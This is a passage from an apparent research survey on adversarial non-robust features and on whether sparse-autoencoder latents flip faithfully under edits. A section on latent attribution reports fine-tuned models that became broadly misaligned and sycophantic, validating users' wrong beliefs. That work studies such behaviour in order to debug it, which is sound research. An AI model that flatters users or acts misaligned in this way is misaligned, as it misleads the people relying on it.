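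Non-robust features also occur in medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five medical datasets. The new classifiers scored well above chance on all five, reaching 59% on a set of tissue images where guessing gives 11%. Some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh found, since Mouton and colleagues didn't use fixed targets.

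Mouton and colleagues also compared standard and adversarially trained classifiers on images with ordinary damage such as blur, noise and compression. On clean tissue images, the standard classifier scored 89% and the adversarially trained one 76%. On damaged ones, the standard classifier fell to 25% and the adversarially trained one to 46%. The researchers attribute the standard classifier's larger drop to non-robust features. If they are right, these features can fail under ordinary damage as well as deliberate attacks. The evidence is indirect, though, because adversarial training changes more than which features a classifier uses.

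### Perturbations that fool only one model

Adversarial perturbations often *transfer*, meaning that a perturbation made for one classifier also fools others. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this happens because two classifiers trained on similar data learn many of the same non-robust patterns, so reversing a pattern affects both. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target dataset and found that the original attacks most often fooled the architectures that learned most from it.

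Nakkiran looked for perturbations that don't transfer. The method uses the classifier under attack and ten others, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. The standard search looks for a perturbation that makes the attacked classifier give the target class. Nakkiran's search minimizes the sum of two errors:

(attacked classifier's error on the target class) + (average error of the other ten on the correct class)

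The perturbation must therefore cause an error in one classifier but not in the other ten. Changing a pattern that all eleven use won't work, because it would affect the other ten as well.

When each pixel could change by at most 8 steps, the search fooled the attacked classifier on 98.6% of images. Only 0.8% of these attacks also worked on a newly trained classifier that the search had not used, compared with 52.1% of attacks from the standard method.

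Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these perturbations. The new classifier classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, but it scored 75.9% on the shifted labels. It had learned the shift from the visible content and almost nothing useful from the perturbations. Crawford and colleagues got similar results in 2026, with 7.8% accuracy on ordinary images for fixed targets and 11.3% for random ones.

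Quirks can arise even when the data contain no fragile patterns. In a toy problem, Nakkiran generated images that were almost entirely black or entirely white, added slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can separate the two kinds perfectly even if an attacker shifts every pixel by almost half the distance between black and white. But after a neural network was trained to fit nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a tiny perturbation changed its prediction on almost every test image. To fit a mislabeled white image among correctly labeled ones, the network has to change its prediction sharply over a short distance. The same network was robust after a single pass through the training data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

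Engstrom and colleagues accept that these perturbations exploit bugs. They also see the result as support for their account of transfer, because a new classifier learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer. Nakkiran concludes that whether one finds predictive features or bugs depends on how one searches. Standard attacks mostly find predictive features, but bugs are abundant too.

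**Distillation.** Wallace (2019) raised a different objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, arguing that the labels a classifier assigns carry information about that classifier, and that the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of this. Wallace trained a classifier briefly, so that it was right on only about 63% of images, and relabeled the training set with its answers. A new classifier trained only on the 18,768 unperturbed images that now had a wrong label still scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

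Engstrom and colleagues reply that the information passed on consists of features. A classifier might label a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green backgrounds, and a new classifier can learn that association and do fairly well with it. If the first classifier's answers depended only on quirks, a new classifier would learn nothing useful from its mistakes. Nakkiran's dataset supports this reply, because its labels also match the attacked classifier's answers, but a new classifier learns almost nothing useful from the perturbations. However, Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels isn't by itself evidence of imperceptible patterns, since the new classifier may have learned something easy to see, such as a green background.

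### How meaningful non-robust features are

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust features help a classifier trained on human labels, but question whether they are useful more broadly. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who attacked latents with one-token edits.) They used a standard classifier to build a dataset meant to contain only non-robust features. They then trained other networks on it without labels, either to match differently altered copies of the same image, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove added noise. Finally, they tested how well a linear classifier could use what each network had learned.

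Li, Wang and colleagues divide each score by the score of a network trained on ordinary images, and take the lowest ratio across all the training methods. The lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.67 on a harder dataset with 200 classes. Attacks transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even with the same architecture. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for a particular kind of training.

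This narrows the original claim, but a given model can still use a shortcut. A classifier trained on labels is brittle if it relies on a fragile pattern, even if a network trained to fill in patches would have ignored that pattern. Taking the lowest ratio is also a demanding standard, since a feature has to help under every method to count as useful.

The finding matters for language models because they learn mostly by predicting the next token, not from human labels. We can't assume they have the same kinds of fragile features as image classifiers. Li, Wang and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels, and these too helped little under other training methods. So training without labels doesn't seem to prevent fragile features, but it may produce different ones.

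In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) asked whether non-robust features are as meaningless as they look. These features may respond to accidental patterns in the dataset that are unrelated to the object, or to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which are easy to disturb even though the whole animal is not. Springer and colleagues call features of the second kind *entangled* with robust ones.

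To test this, they trained classifiers on perturbed images with random or fixed targets, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the classifiers on images rebuilt to keep only the patterns that an adversarially trained classifier uses. If non-robust features responded only to accidents of the dataset, these classifiers should have done no better than chance.

On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the random-target classifier scored 21 to 23%. The fixed-target classifier, which rules out leakage, scored only 11 to 14% on CIFAR-10 but 22 to 24% on the nine-class ImageNet set. Springer and colleagues treat the fixed-target scores as minimum estimates, because the visible content pushes this classifier towards the wrong answer. The evidence for entanglement is therefore clear on the ImageNet set but slight on CIFAR-10, and it depends on how completely the rebuilding removed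 the separate non-robust patterns.

With entanglement, a fragile latent could respond to a small part of a meaningful pattern. Its label could then be roughly right on ordinary text, even if a slight edit switches the latent off. A sensible label is therefore no evidence that the underlying feature is robust.

### Measuring how much of an attack is a quirk

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how much a given attack relies on predictive features and how much on quirks, which they call adversarial bugs. They compare the attacked classifier with copies (four in the main experiments) trained in the same way from different random starting weights. The copies' answers should change too if a perturbation changes a pattern in the data that all the classifiers have learned, but should stay much the same if it exploits a quirk of the attacked classifier.

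The measure is called JS_Δ. Each copy gives a probability for every class, and f̃ is the average of these probabilities over the copies. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. Then

JS_Δ = JS(f̃(original image), f̃(perturbed image)) / D

where D is the average distance between f̃ for two ordinary images, one from the original class and one from the class that the attacked classifier now gives. Dividing by D corrects for how confident the copies usually are.

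Suppose an attack changes the classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog". If the copies gave the original image a 95% chance of being a cat and still give it 94% after the perturbation, JS_Δ is near 0, and the attack exploited a quirk. If they instead give it a 90% chance of being a dog, JS_Δ is near 1, and the perturbation changed the copies' predictions about as much as replacing the cat with a dog would.

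The method assumes that retrained copies learn much the same predictive features. Crawford and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained from different starting weights often learn very similar class boundaries, but warn that the assumption may fail where results vary a lot between training runs. If only one copy learned a predictive pattern, an attack on that pattern would look like a quirk. The copies could also share a weakness that comes from how networks store features, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes. An attack on that weakness would look like a change to a data feature.

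Training often augments images with random changes, such as flips, crops, small rotations and color shifts. A classifier trained this way should rely on patterns that survive these changes. Crawford and colleagues therefore expected attacks on predictive features to still work after the changes, and attacks on quirks to fail.

One experiment applied the random changes from training to two sets of perturbed images, one made with a standard attack and the other with Nakkiran's method, which designs perturbations not to transfer. Of the standard-attack images, 95.1% kept the attacker's target label and 4.5% went back to the correct one. Of the images made with Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% kept the target label and 85.7% went back to the correct one.

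This is good evidence that the two kinds of attack work differently, but the test compares extremes. The standard attack could move each pixel by up to 16 steps, and at that size it relies almost entirely on predictive features, which Nakkiran's method is designed to avoid. We can't infer from this test how a weaker or mixed attack would behave.

Crawford and colleagues measured JS_Δ for successful attacks of different sizes on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of attacks with JS_Δ below 0.1, those that look most like quirks. Sharpness-aware training searches for weights whose error stays low even if they change slightly.

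| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 3.5% |

For an ordinary classifier, most successful attacks of the smallest size appear to exploit quirks, but almost none do at 8 steps. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a quirk often takes a smaller perturbation than changing a predictive feature, and that standard attacks tend to change predictive features once they are large enough to do so. They found the same shift on a set of photographed house numbers.

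The percentages are shares of *successful* attacks, so a falling share doesn't always mean fewer quirks. The attack lowers accuracy from 94.1% to 66.5% at 1 step and to 3.7% at 3 steps. A rough calculation suggests that attacks with low JS_Δ rise from about 18% of all images to about 36%, even though their share of successes falls. Quirks still exist at 8 steps. Nakkiran's method worked on 98.6% of images at that size because it searched for quirks, whereas a standard search usually finds a predictive feature.

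The high share at 1 step may also be partly due to the measure. If the attacked classifier only just recognizes an image as a cat, weakening a shared cat feature very slightly might change its answer while hardly moving the copies' probabilities. JS_Δ would then be near 0 even though the attack used a predictive feature. The share at 1 step also depends on the cut-off, and falls from 64.3% to 23.1% when the limit is 0.01 instead of 0.1. Crawford and colleagues say that the two kinds of attack probably lie on a spectrum.

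The results for sharpness-aware training are further evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct. When Crawford and colleagues moved a perturbed image slightly in random directions, attacks with low JS_Δ stopped working much sooner than those with high JS_Δ. This suggested that quirks depend on places where the classifier's output changes abruptly, and that smoother training might remove them.

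Sharpness-aware training greatly reduced the share of attacks with low JS_Δ and raised accuracy against the smallest attacks from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it didn't make the predictive features any more robust. Crawford and colleagues used the copies to find perturbations that change shared features, and measured how long these had to be to fool each classifier. The average length was 0.38 with both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, but 1.61 with adversarial training.

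Adversarial training seems to protect against both weaknesses. Few of the smaller attacks succeeded, though the shares in the adversarial training column look high. At 5 steps, these attacks lowered accuracy only from 87.8% to 78.8%.

JS_Δ also helps to explain why training on the "robust" dataset gives so little protection. At 8 steps, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on the resulting classifier had a JS_Δ below 0.1, so few of them seem to have exploited quirks. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the classifier had gone back to using non-robust features, even though the dataset was meant to exclude them. They suggest that robust features may be made up of useful non-robust ones, which fits the entanglement that Springer and colleagues found.

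### Errors on unedited images

*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that non-robust features can mislead a classifier even on unperturbed images. It compares a standard classifier with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs. The standard classifier was wrong and the adversarially trained one was right on about 4% of them, while the reverse happened on 10%.

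When Zhang and colleagues removed fine detail from the images in the first group, the standard classifier got up to 32% of them right. Cropping 2% from the edges moved about a third of the images out of the group, but others joined it, so its size hardly changed. They conclude that small changes redistribute this kind of error without reducing it.

Some of this has a simpler explanation. The first group consists of images that the standard classifier got wrong, perhaps often by a narrow margin, so almost any small change would correct some of them. The same change would also cause errors on some images that the classifier had barely got right. We would then expect the group's members to change while its size stayed about the same, whether or not non-robust features were responsible.

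These errors also may not come from predictive patterns. Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail from misclassified images onto correctly classified ones, and the second image received the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. If the detail generally predicted that class, we might expect it to change the label more often. Errors that depend on one image's exact layout and disappear after a small crop look more like the quirks in the augmentation test, but confirming this would require checking whether retrained copies of the model make the same mistakes.

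### Two ways for an accurate latent to flip

A model can therefore be brittle because it relies on a fragile pattern that usually works, or because its own learned computation has a weak spot. An accurate latent, meaning one whose encoder row measures exactly the quantity that the later layers use, could flip in either case. If an edit reverses a non-robust feature, that quantity changes, and the latent flips if the change is large enough to cross its cut-off. If an edit exploits a quirk, it moves the activation in a direction that the later layers respond to, and a latent that measures this direction can also flip. Both flips are faithful because each matches a change in a quantity that the model uses.

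The latent's label can be misleading in both cases. Suppose a perturbation makes an image classifier classify a cat as a deer, and a "deer" latent activates. The latent accurately reflects the classifier's internal state, but the picture contains no deer. The activation would be an error for someone using the latent to find out what the image contains, but useful to someone studying why the classifier output "deer".

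A retrained model will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so a similar edit should often affect it too, but a quirk will usually disappear. If a latent flips in one model and nothing comparable happens in a retrained copy, the SAE may be at fault, or the first model may have had a quirk that the latent tracked correctly.

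## When a latent tracks something the model uses

When an edit flips a latent, we need to know whether the model's later layers responded to the change that made it flip. A probe can show that the activation contains a property, and an experiment can show that the model usually responds to the latent. Such evidence is easier to get, but it isn't enough to show that a particular flip is faithful.

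### Four conditions, from weakest to strongest

- **Information:** the activation carries information about the property, so a classifier could detect it there.
- **Movement:** the edit moved the activation along the latent's direction.
- **Response:** the later layers compute something different because of that movement.
- **Ordinary response:** the later layers respond as they do when the latent changes on ordinary inputs.

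A flip is faithful if it meets the response condition. Whether the response is ordinary matters when we want to interpret the flip using what we know about the latent from ordinary text. Reversing a non-robust feature should produce an ordinary response, because the later layers process the pattern as they would in any other input. An edit that exploits a quirk may not produce one, because it can trigger computations that ordinary inputs never trigger.

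Researchers usually intervene along a latent's decoder column, d, and not its encoder row, w, so "the latent's direction" means d here. Let r be the weights that some unit in a later layer applies to the activation. Then

- an edit that moves the activation by Δh changes the later unit's input by r·Δh
- a researcher who pushes the activation a distance α along d changes the later unit's input by α(r·d).

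Interventions therefore measure r·d, but whether a flip is faithful depends on r·Δh. The two are closely related only if the edit moved the activation mainly along d.

The philosophical literature has similar conditions. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out criteria for saying that a language model represents a property. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), one criterion is that the model uses the information to perform its task, and another is that the activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. The 2025 paper rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own.

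### A property the model doesn't use

A model can carry information that it never uses. Suppose a layer's weights W map the direction v to zero. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the layer's output stays the same however far the activation moves along v. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) uses such directions as its basic example of a harmless change. A latent along v could have an accurate label and switch on or off whenever the property it names changed, without affecting the layer's output.

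In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and used a linear probe that detects truth in its activations. They ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE by how closely each latent's direction lines up with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly a small change in the latent's value would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

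Next, they deleted, or *ablated*, groups of latents by subtracting each latent's contribution z·d (its value times its direction) from the activation and letting the model continue. Deleting 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and deleting 54 changed it on 27%. Deleting latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and deleting random latents changed 1%. The probe's output shifted about five times as much when they deleted the probe-only latents as when they deleted the shared ones.

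The contrast comes partly from the ranking methods, because one of them already measures how strongly the output responds to each latent. The probe ranking also ignores whether a latent is active on these statements, and deleting an inactive latent does nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues accounted for both alignment and activity, deleting 16 latents changed 17.6% of answers. The gap was also narrower when they chose the latents on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Deleting shared latents then changed 12.2% of answers, and deleting probe-only latents changed 8.5%. The model may therefore use many of the probe's latents weakly.

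A successful probe meets only the information condition. That includes the probes with which Li and colleagues checked their edited texts.

### A feature with a duplicate

Deletion can also make a feature look unused when the model does use it. Suppose two directions each indicate, with a strength of 1, that the text is in French, and a later unit turns on when the sum of their strengths exceeds 0.5. Deleting either direction leaves a sum of 1, so the unit stays on unless both are deleted.

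*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the latents behind chatbot personas, describes a common source of such duplicates. A model attends to the same information at several tokens, so if a researcher removes a behavior at one position, the model can derive it again from another. The study instead uses *steering*, which adds a multiple of d to the activation, because an added signal can have a visible effect even when other copies exist.

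Duplicates also affect how we should classify a flip. If an edit to the French text removes both copies, the later unit turns off, and the two latents that tracked them have flipped faithfully. If the edit removes only one copy, the unit doesn't respond, so the flip of that copy's latent fails the response condition on this input, even though the latent tracks a feature the model uses.

### A push that no input would produce

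Steering can produce an activation that no input would produce. Grant and colleagues show this problem with a tiny network that has three ReLU units and answers "A" if their sum is positive and "B" otherwise. They subtract the average B activation from the average A activation and add the difference to each B activation.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
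| A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first example, after the push | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second example, after the push | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The push gives the expected answer in both examples, but in the first it works only through unit 3, which is zero on every natural input. Someone who checked only the answers would think they had found how the network normally recognizes A. In an extended version of the network, the same push gives "A" in some contexts and a third answer in others.

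In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked for a way to detect this problem in language models. They planted hidden units in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The units stay at zero on every test prompt, but an intervention can activate them. Switching the units off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

The test reruns each intervention while keeping every neuron in the later layers within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If the model's preference for the answer then shrinks, the intervention probably relied on unusual activity. The test was scored on pairs of successful interventions, one that depended on the planted units and one that did not, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. It told the two apart 82 to 100% of the time when the planted units pushed individual neurons out of range. When every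 neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, this fell to 39 to 70% in the three larger models.

On a task about "he" and "she", two common measures of how far the intervention had moved the activation from natural ones did worse than guessing in every model. So an intervention isn't safe just because the resulting activation is close to a natural one.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5 7B, about 30% did in one kind of search on a grammar task, but that search excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The problem may therefore be uncommon with simpler interventions, although the test can miss unusual combinations.

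Unlike with steering, the model computes the activation itself when it reads an edited text. But a text as odd as "Colgate mycelium cut workforce" might also activate units that stay at zero on ordinary text. If so, the later layers would respond, but not as they do to ordinary text.

### Deleting latents for single words

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a large deletion study on latents that respond to one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan". Researchers know which word deleting such a latent should affect. Wherever one was active in 4,096 passages of web text, they deleted it and recorded the change in the word's logit, the model's score for that word. They compared this with the change from deleting random latents of similar strength from the same SAE.

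The deletions lowered the word's score significantly more than the control deletions in 178 of the 208 layers tested, but the typical effect was tiny. The table gives the median drop in score for each combination of model and SAE. GemmaScope and LlamaScope are public collections of SAEs, and BatchTopK is a variant of TopK.

| Model and SAE | Single-word latents | Control latents | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
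| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | 0.0024 | 0.0001 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 0.0050 | 0.0001 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GemmaScope | 0.0055 | 0 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | 0.0030 | 0.0004 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 0.0270 | 0.0004 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LlamaScope | 0.3744 | 0.0012 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, LlamaScope | 0.0031 | 0 | 96% |

If the other words' scores stay the same, a drop of 0.005 lowers the odds of the word by about 0.5%, and a drop of 0.37 lowers them by about 31%. The averages are larger than the medians because some latents matter much more than others, especially near the output. In Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last.

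These figures may understate how much the model uses the latents. When a latent is active because the text already contains "Manhattan", the score measures whether "Manhattan" comes next. If the model uses the latent to predict "Bridge" instead, the score does not count that use.

*Recovery* is the share of latents whose word keeps roughly the same rank among the candidate words after the deletion, judged from the activation at that layer. High recovery could mean that other latents make up for the missing one, which is how Cho and colleagues interpret it, or that the latent contributed little in the first place. The control latents, which they describe as inert, recovered at least 99.96% of the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, recovery was 98% even though the deletions had by far the largest typical effect on the output, so the rank at one layer can miss effects that appear later.

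The effect of deleting a latent also depends on the SAE. At the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, deleting the latent for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered its score by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. In a comparison of TopK SAEs, the average drop was 0.152 when 25 latents could be active at once and 0.036 when 100 could. A latent seems to matter more when fewer others are active with it. We therefore can't assume that a deletion result for one SAE's latent holds for another SAE's latent with the same label.

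### Pushing along latent directions

If SAEs find the directions that a model uses, pushing the activation along them should change the output more than pushing it in other directions. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported this pattern in 2024, but *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) shows that it depends on which other directions are used for comparison. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and choosing a completely random direction doesn't account for this. A latent's direction might have a larger effect than a random one only because activations usually vary more along it.

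Lee and Heimersheim therefore compared latent directions with a second baseline, the difference between two random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations. They moved activations in the middle of GPT-2 by up to 101 units along each direction (two real activations are typically 82 units apart) and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed over 2 million tokens. Latent directions from all the SAEs had more effect than completely random directions. Compared with the second, better baseline, their effect was larger for some SAEs and smaller for others.

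Directions from sparser SAEs, which have fewer active latents, had larger effects, much as in the TopK comparison by Cho and colleagues. Daniel (2024), in a forum version of the same study, suggests that these directions may line up better with those along which activations vary most, so the larger effects may not mean that sparser SAEs find more important features. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, instead of only its activations, didn't find directions with stronger effects.

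The size of the push also matters. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved early activations in small steps and measured the change at the last layer. The last layer changed little at first and then abruptly. On average, the change was sharpest at a distance of about 21 when they moved towards another real activation, and about 26 towards a random point with matching statistics. The initial flat region, or *plateau*, was less pronounced around artificial mixtures of latents than around real activations.

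A small push to an activation on a plateau may have almost no effect even if the model uses the feature, while a push large enough to move it off the plateau may produce an unnatural activation. A latent close to its cut-off could also switch on or off while the activation stays on the plateau, reflecting a change that the later layers largely suppress.

Setting a latent to a very high value does not always clearly change a model's predictions. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, did this in an image model and found that only 1,322 of 12,000 latents clearly shifted its predictions towards particular concepts. The model may not use the others, they may work only in combination, or the vocabulary of about 5,000 concepts may lack the right word. A bug can also hide an effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026),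 which tests latents in a toy model with known features, reports one that moved a latent in the wrong direction. The output's ReLU removed the effect, so the measured effect was exactly zero.

A large effect doesn't confirm the latent's label either. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Michael A. (2026) steered latents whose top passages were AI systems' disclaimers about themselves. Steering them produced a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model. In three models, strong pushes along latent directions also damaged performance on unrelated tasks, while equally strong pushes in random directions didn't, so the models clearly respond to the latent directions.

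### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs an activation h exactly, so h = ĥ + e, where ĥ is the reconstruction and e is the error. If the error were only noise, replacing h with ĥ should disturb the model no more than replacing h with a random point at the same distance from it. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that the reconstruction disturbed GPT-2's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random point did. SAE reconstructions therefore seemed to leave out something the model uses.

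Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test and confirmed the result for completely random points. But with their better baseline, most of the gap disappeared, although the match varied by layer. So SAE errors may not be unusually harmful for their size, but they are still more harmful than completely random noise, which suggests they contain some of the variation that later layers respond to.

This is important for flips because the error can absorb part of one. In the earlier JumpReLU example, a latent fell from 0.6 to zero when its pre-activation fell by only 0.2. Suppose the activation moved by −0.2 along d and no other latent changed. Then

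- the rebuilt activation ĥ changes by −0.6 along d
- the error e changes by +0.4 along d
- the full activation h changes by −0.2 along d.

The later layers receive h, so they respond to the 0.2. If a researcher passes them ĥ instead, they respond to the 0.6.

### Linking latents to bad behavior

Researchers also use causal evidence to trace unwanted behavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, work at OpenAI, where SAEs typically have about 2 million latents. Testing each one separately would take too long, so they estimate its effect from a gradient. Let g be the rate at which the model's loss on a given response changes as the activation changes, and let h̄ be the average activation over many prompts. The attribution of a latent is

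−(g·d) × ((h − h̄)·d)

The first factor is how strongly the response depends on the direction, and the second is how far the activation lies along it compared with the average. If g·d is −0.2 and the activation lies 3 units further along d than average, the attribution is 0.6. Replacing the activation's component along d with its average would raise the loss by roughly 0.6, making the response less likely.

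Their first case was a model that began to misbehave more broadly after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They compared 35 pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompts and took the 100 latents whose attribution differed most between the two. They then steered with each latent and had GPT-5 grade the results. More of these latents changed the behavior than of the 100 whose activity differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. A second case, on a model that wrongly validated users' beliefs, gave the same result with 148 pairs.

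The same latent ranked first in both cases. Steering a well-behaved model with it increased misaligned behavior by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the latent's top passages as long political arguments, but steering with it produced provocative and aggressive text. As in Michael A.'s experiments, the top passages were a poor guide to what the latent does.

This is good evidence that the direction matters for the behavior. We can infer little from it about when the latent flips, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing project the activation directly onto d, ignoring the encoder and the cut-off. A direction can have a high attribution even when the SAE sets its latent to zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also warn that the estimate is poor where the gradient changes quickly or the response is flat, as it is on a plateau.

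### From ordinary inputs to edited ones

If deleting a latent has a larger effect than deleting similar ones, and steering with it has a matching effect, we can conclude that the later layers usually respond to its direction on the kind of input tested. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that steering effects vary between inputs and sometimes go against the intended direction, so this conclusion holds only on average.

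A latent can pass these tests and still flip unfaithfully after an edit. For example, an activation could have two coordinates, and a latent could have d = (1, 0), w = (1, 1) and a threshold of 0.5. If a later unit uses only the first coordinate, then r = (1, 0).

| Activation | Pre-activation | Latent | Later unit's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input: (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Same input with the latent deleted: (0, 0) | – | – | 0 |
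| Edit that lowers the second coordinate: (0.6, −0.5) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Edit that lowers the first coordinate: (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Deleting the latent removes the later unit's whole input, so the latent looks essential. If the second coordinate hardly varies on ordinary inputs, the latent also tracks the later unit's input almost perfectly. Both edits turn the latent off, so someone who saw only the latent couldn't tell them apart, but only the edit that lowers the first coordinate changes what the later unit receives.

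An adversarial search makes such a mismatch more likely because it selects the activation changes that affect the latent most, including changes that ordinary text rarely produces and that the deletion and steering tests never covered. To classify a particular flip, researchers have to test how later layers respond to the activation change that the edit caused, for example by transplanting that change into a run on the original text.

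## The argument from a brittle model to brittle latents

Testing flips one at a time is slow, so it would help to know whether fragility alone is evidence of a flaw in an SAE. One argument concludes that it isn't. Here "dictionary" means the SAE's latents and the encoder that sets their values.

1. The model relies on some features that small perturbations reverse.
2. In an accurate dictionary, latents track the features the model relies on.
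3. So an accurate dictionary contains latents that small perturbations flip.
4. So fragility alone does not show that a dictionary is inaccurate.

Similar reasoning appears in work on other kinds of explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that a faithful explanation of an overly sensitive model will itself be sensitive. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), however, treats similar explanations for similar inputs as a basic requirement. No method can meet this requirement and be faithful if the model handles similar inputs differently. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) argues that if a model's output changes slightly under transformations that shouldn't matter, a faithful explanation should also change, but only slightly.

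### What follows from the premises

The inference to fragile latents is valid if "track" and "reverse" are defined strongly enough. Suppose a latent tracks a feature if it is non-zero exactly when the feature is present, on both ordinary and edited inputs, and a perturbation reverses a feature if it removes a present feature or adds an absent one. Then any perturbation that reverses a feature must also turn the latent that tracks it on or off. The inference fails under weaker definitions. If a latent tracks its feature only on ordinary text, it might not change when an edit reverses the feature. If reversing a feature only means weakening it enough to cause a model error, a perturbation could do that without taking the latent below its cut-off.

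The last step is also valid, because it requires only that an accurate dictionary could have a fragile latent. That possibility is enough to refute the rule that fragile latents prove a fault. Anyone who wants to prove a fault from fragility would first have to rule out a brittle model.

But the argument doesn't show that any observed flip is faithful, since a brittle model can also have a faulty dictionary. Fragility can still be evidence of a fault. Suppose a dictionary is equally likely to be accurate or faulty, and that a synonym swap flips a given latent 10% of the time if the dictionary is accurate and 40% of the time if it is faulty. One flip then raises the probability of a fault from 50% to 80%. If the model is so brittle that even an accurate dictionary's latent would flip 35% of the time, the probability rises only to 53%. How much the argument weakens the evidence against SAEs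 in practice therefore depends on how brittle the model is.

### Whether language models rely on brittle features

The best evidence for brittle features is the work of Ilyas and colleagues on image classifiers, so language models need evidence of their own.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open models, on 21,606 statements of fact, such as which country a place is in. Each type of fact had its own sentence template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They then changed either the meaning or the template and measured how often the models still completed the fact correctly.

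| Model size | Original wording | Antonyms, same template | Paraphrase, new template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 53% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 75% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 84% |

Replacing key words with their antonyms barely changed accuracy, while a paraphrase with the same meaning lowered it, especially in the smallest model. The template predicted the answer in training, and rewording removes that template. A latent that tracked the template would switch off under a paraphrase, and this change would accurately reflect the model's own sensitivity to wording.

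However, Shaib and colleagues built this correlation into the training data. They also tested models without this extra training, and the results varied. When classifying the sentiment of tweets, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 85% when synonyms replaced some words of a familiar template, 59% with a paraphrase and 48% with a template from another subject. Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model from Meta, scored 84% when judging whether one sentence implies another, and still 81% with a template from another subject.

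Reversible features are also likely in language models for a simpler reason, which is that the exact wording of a text helps predict the next token. For example, more formal words are likely to follow "purchase" than "buy". Swapping these synonyms reverses the formality feature, and the model's predictions should change in response. The premise is therefore easy to satisfy for features of wording. It is much less certain for features of meaning, where a flip would be more surprising.

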